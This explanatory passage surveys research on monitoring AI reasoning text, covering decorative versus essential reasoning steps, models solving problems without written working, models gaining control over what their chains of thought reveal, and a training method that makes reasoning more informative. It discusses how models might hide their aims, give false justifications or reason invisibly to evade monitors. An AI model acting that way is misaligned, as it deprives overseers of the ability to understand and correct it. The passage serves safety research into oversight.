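A monitor needs text that reveals what the model is doing, whether or not the model uses that text. A decorative sentence that accurately states a harmful plan is useful to a monitor, while a calculation essential to that plan can reveal nothing about its purpose. The share of decorative steps is therefore a poor measure of how well monitoring works. False justifications and decisions that leave no trace in the text are bigger problems than decorative steps. The TrueThinking experiments also show that the same words can lead to different answers depending on the activations behind them, so a monitor can't always tell from the text how much a particular step affected the answer.

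The serial limit is monitors' best protection, but it covers fewer tasks than it did in 2025. The latest figures come from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade (*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*).

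Monitoring also depends on models being unable to choose freely what their reasoning reveals. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that models had little control over this. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase that control. The company expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, though it calls its two measures, how well models control their reasoning text and how well they perform without it, imperfect proxies. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected.

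Long reasoning still seems to be visible. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and suggests that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a model can write down useful information without saying what the information is for. Both points can be true, because a model that needs the text as working memory has to write some results there but doesn't have to explain its aims.

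Developers may be able to make the text more informative through training. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its chain of thought C is informative about its own output Y. The measure is mutual information:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

where H is uncertainty in bits. If a model gives a safe response half the time and an unsafe one otherwise, the uncertainty is 1 bit. A text that always reveals which response will follow removes all of it, and a text that reveals nothing removes none. The method improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models without that problem. It does not require the text to cause the output, since an accurate report would earn the same reward as working memory. But a text can predict the output and still give false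 reasons for it, so monitors would need to check those reasons separately.
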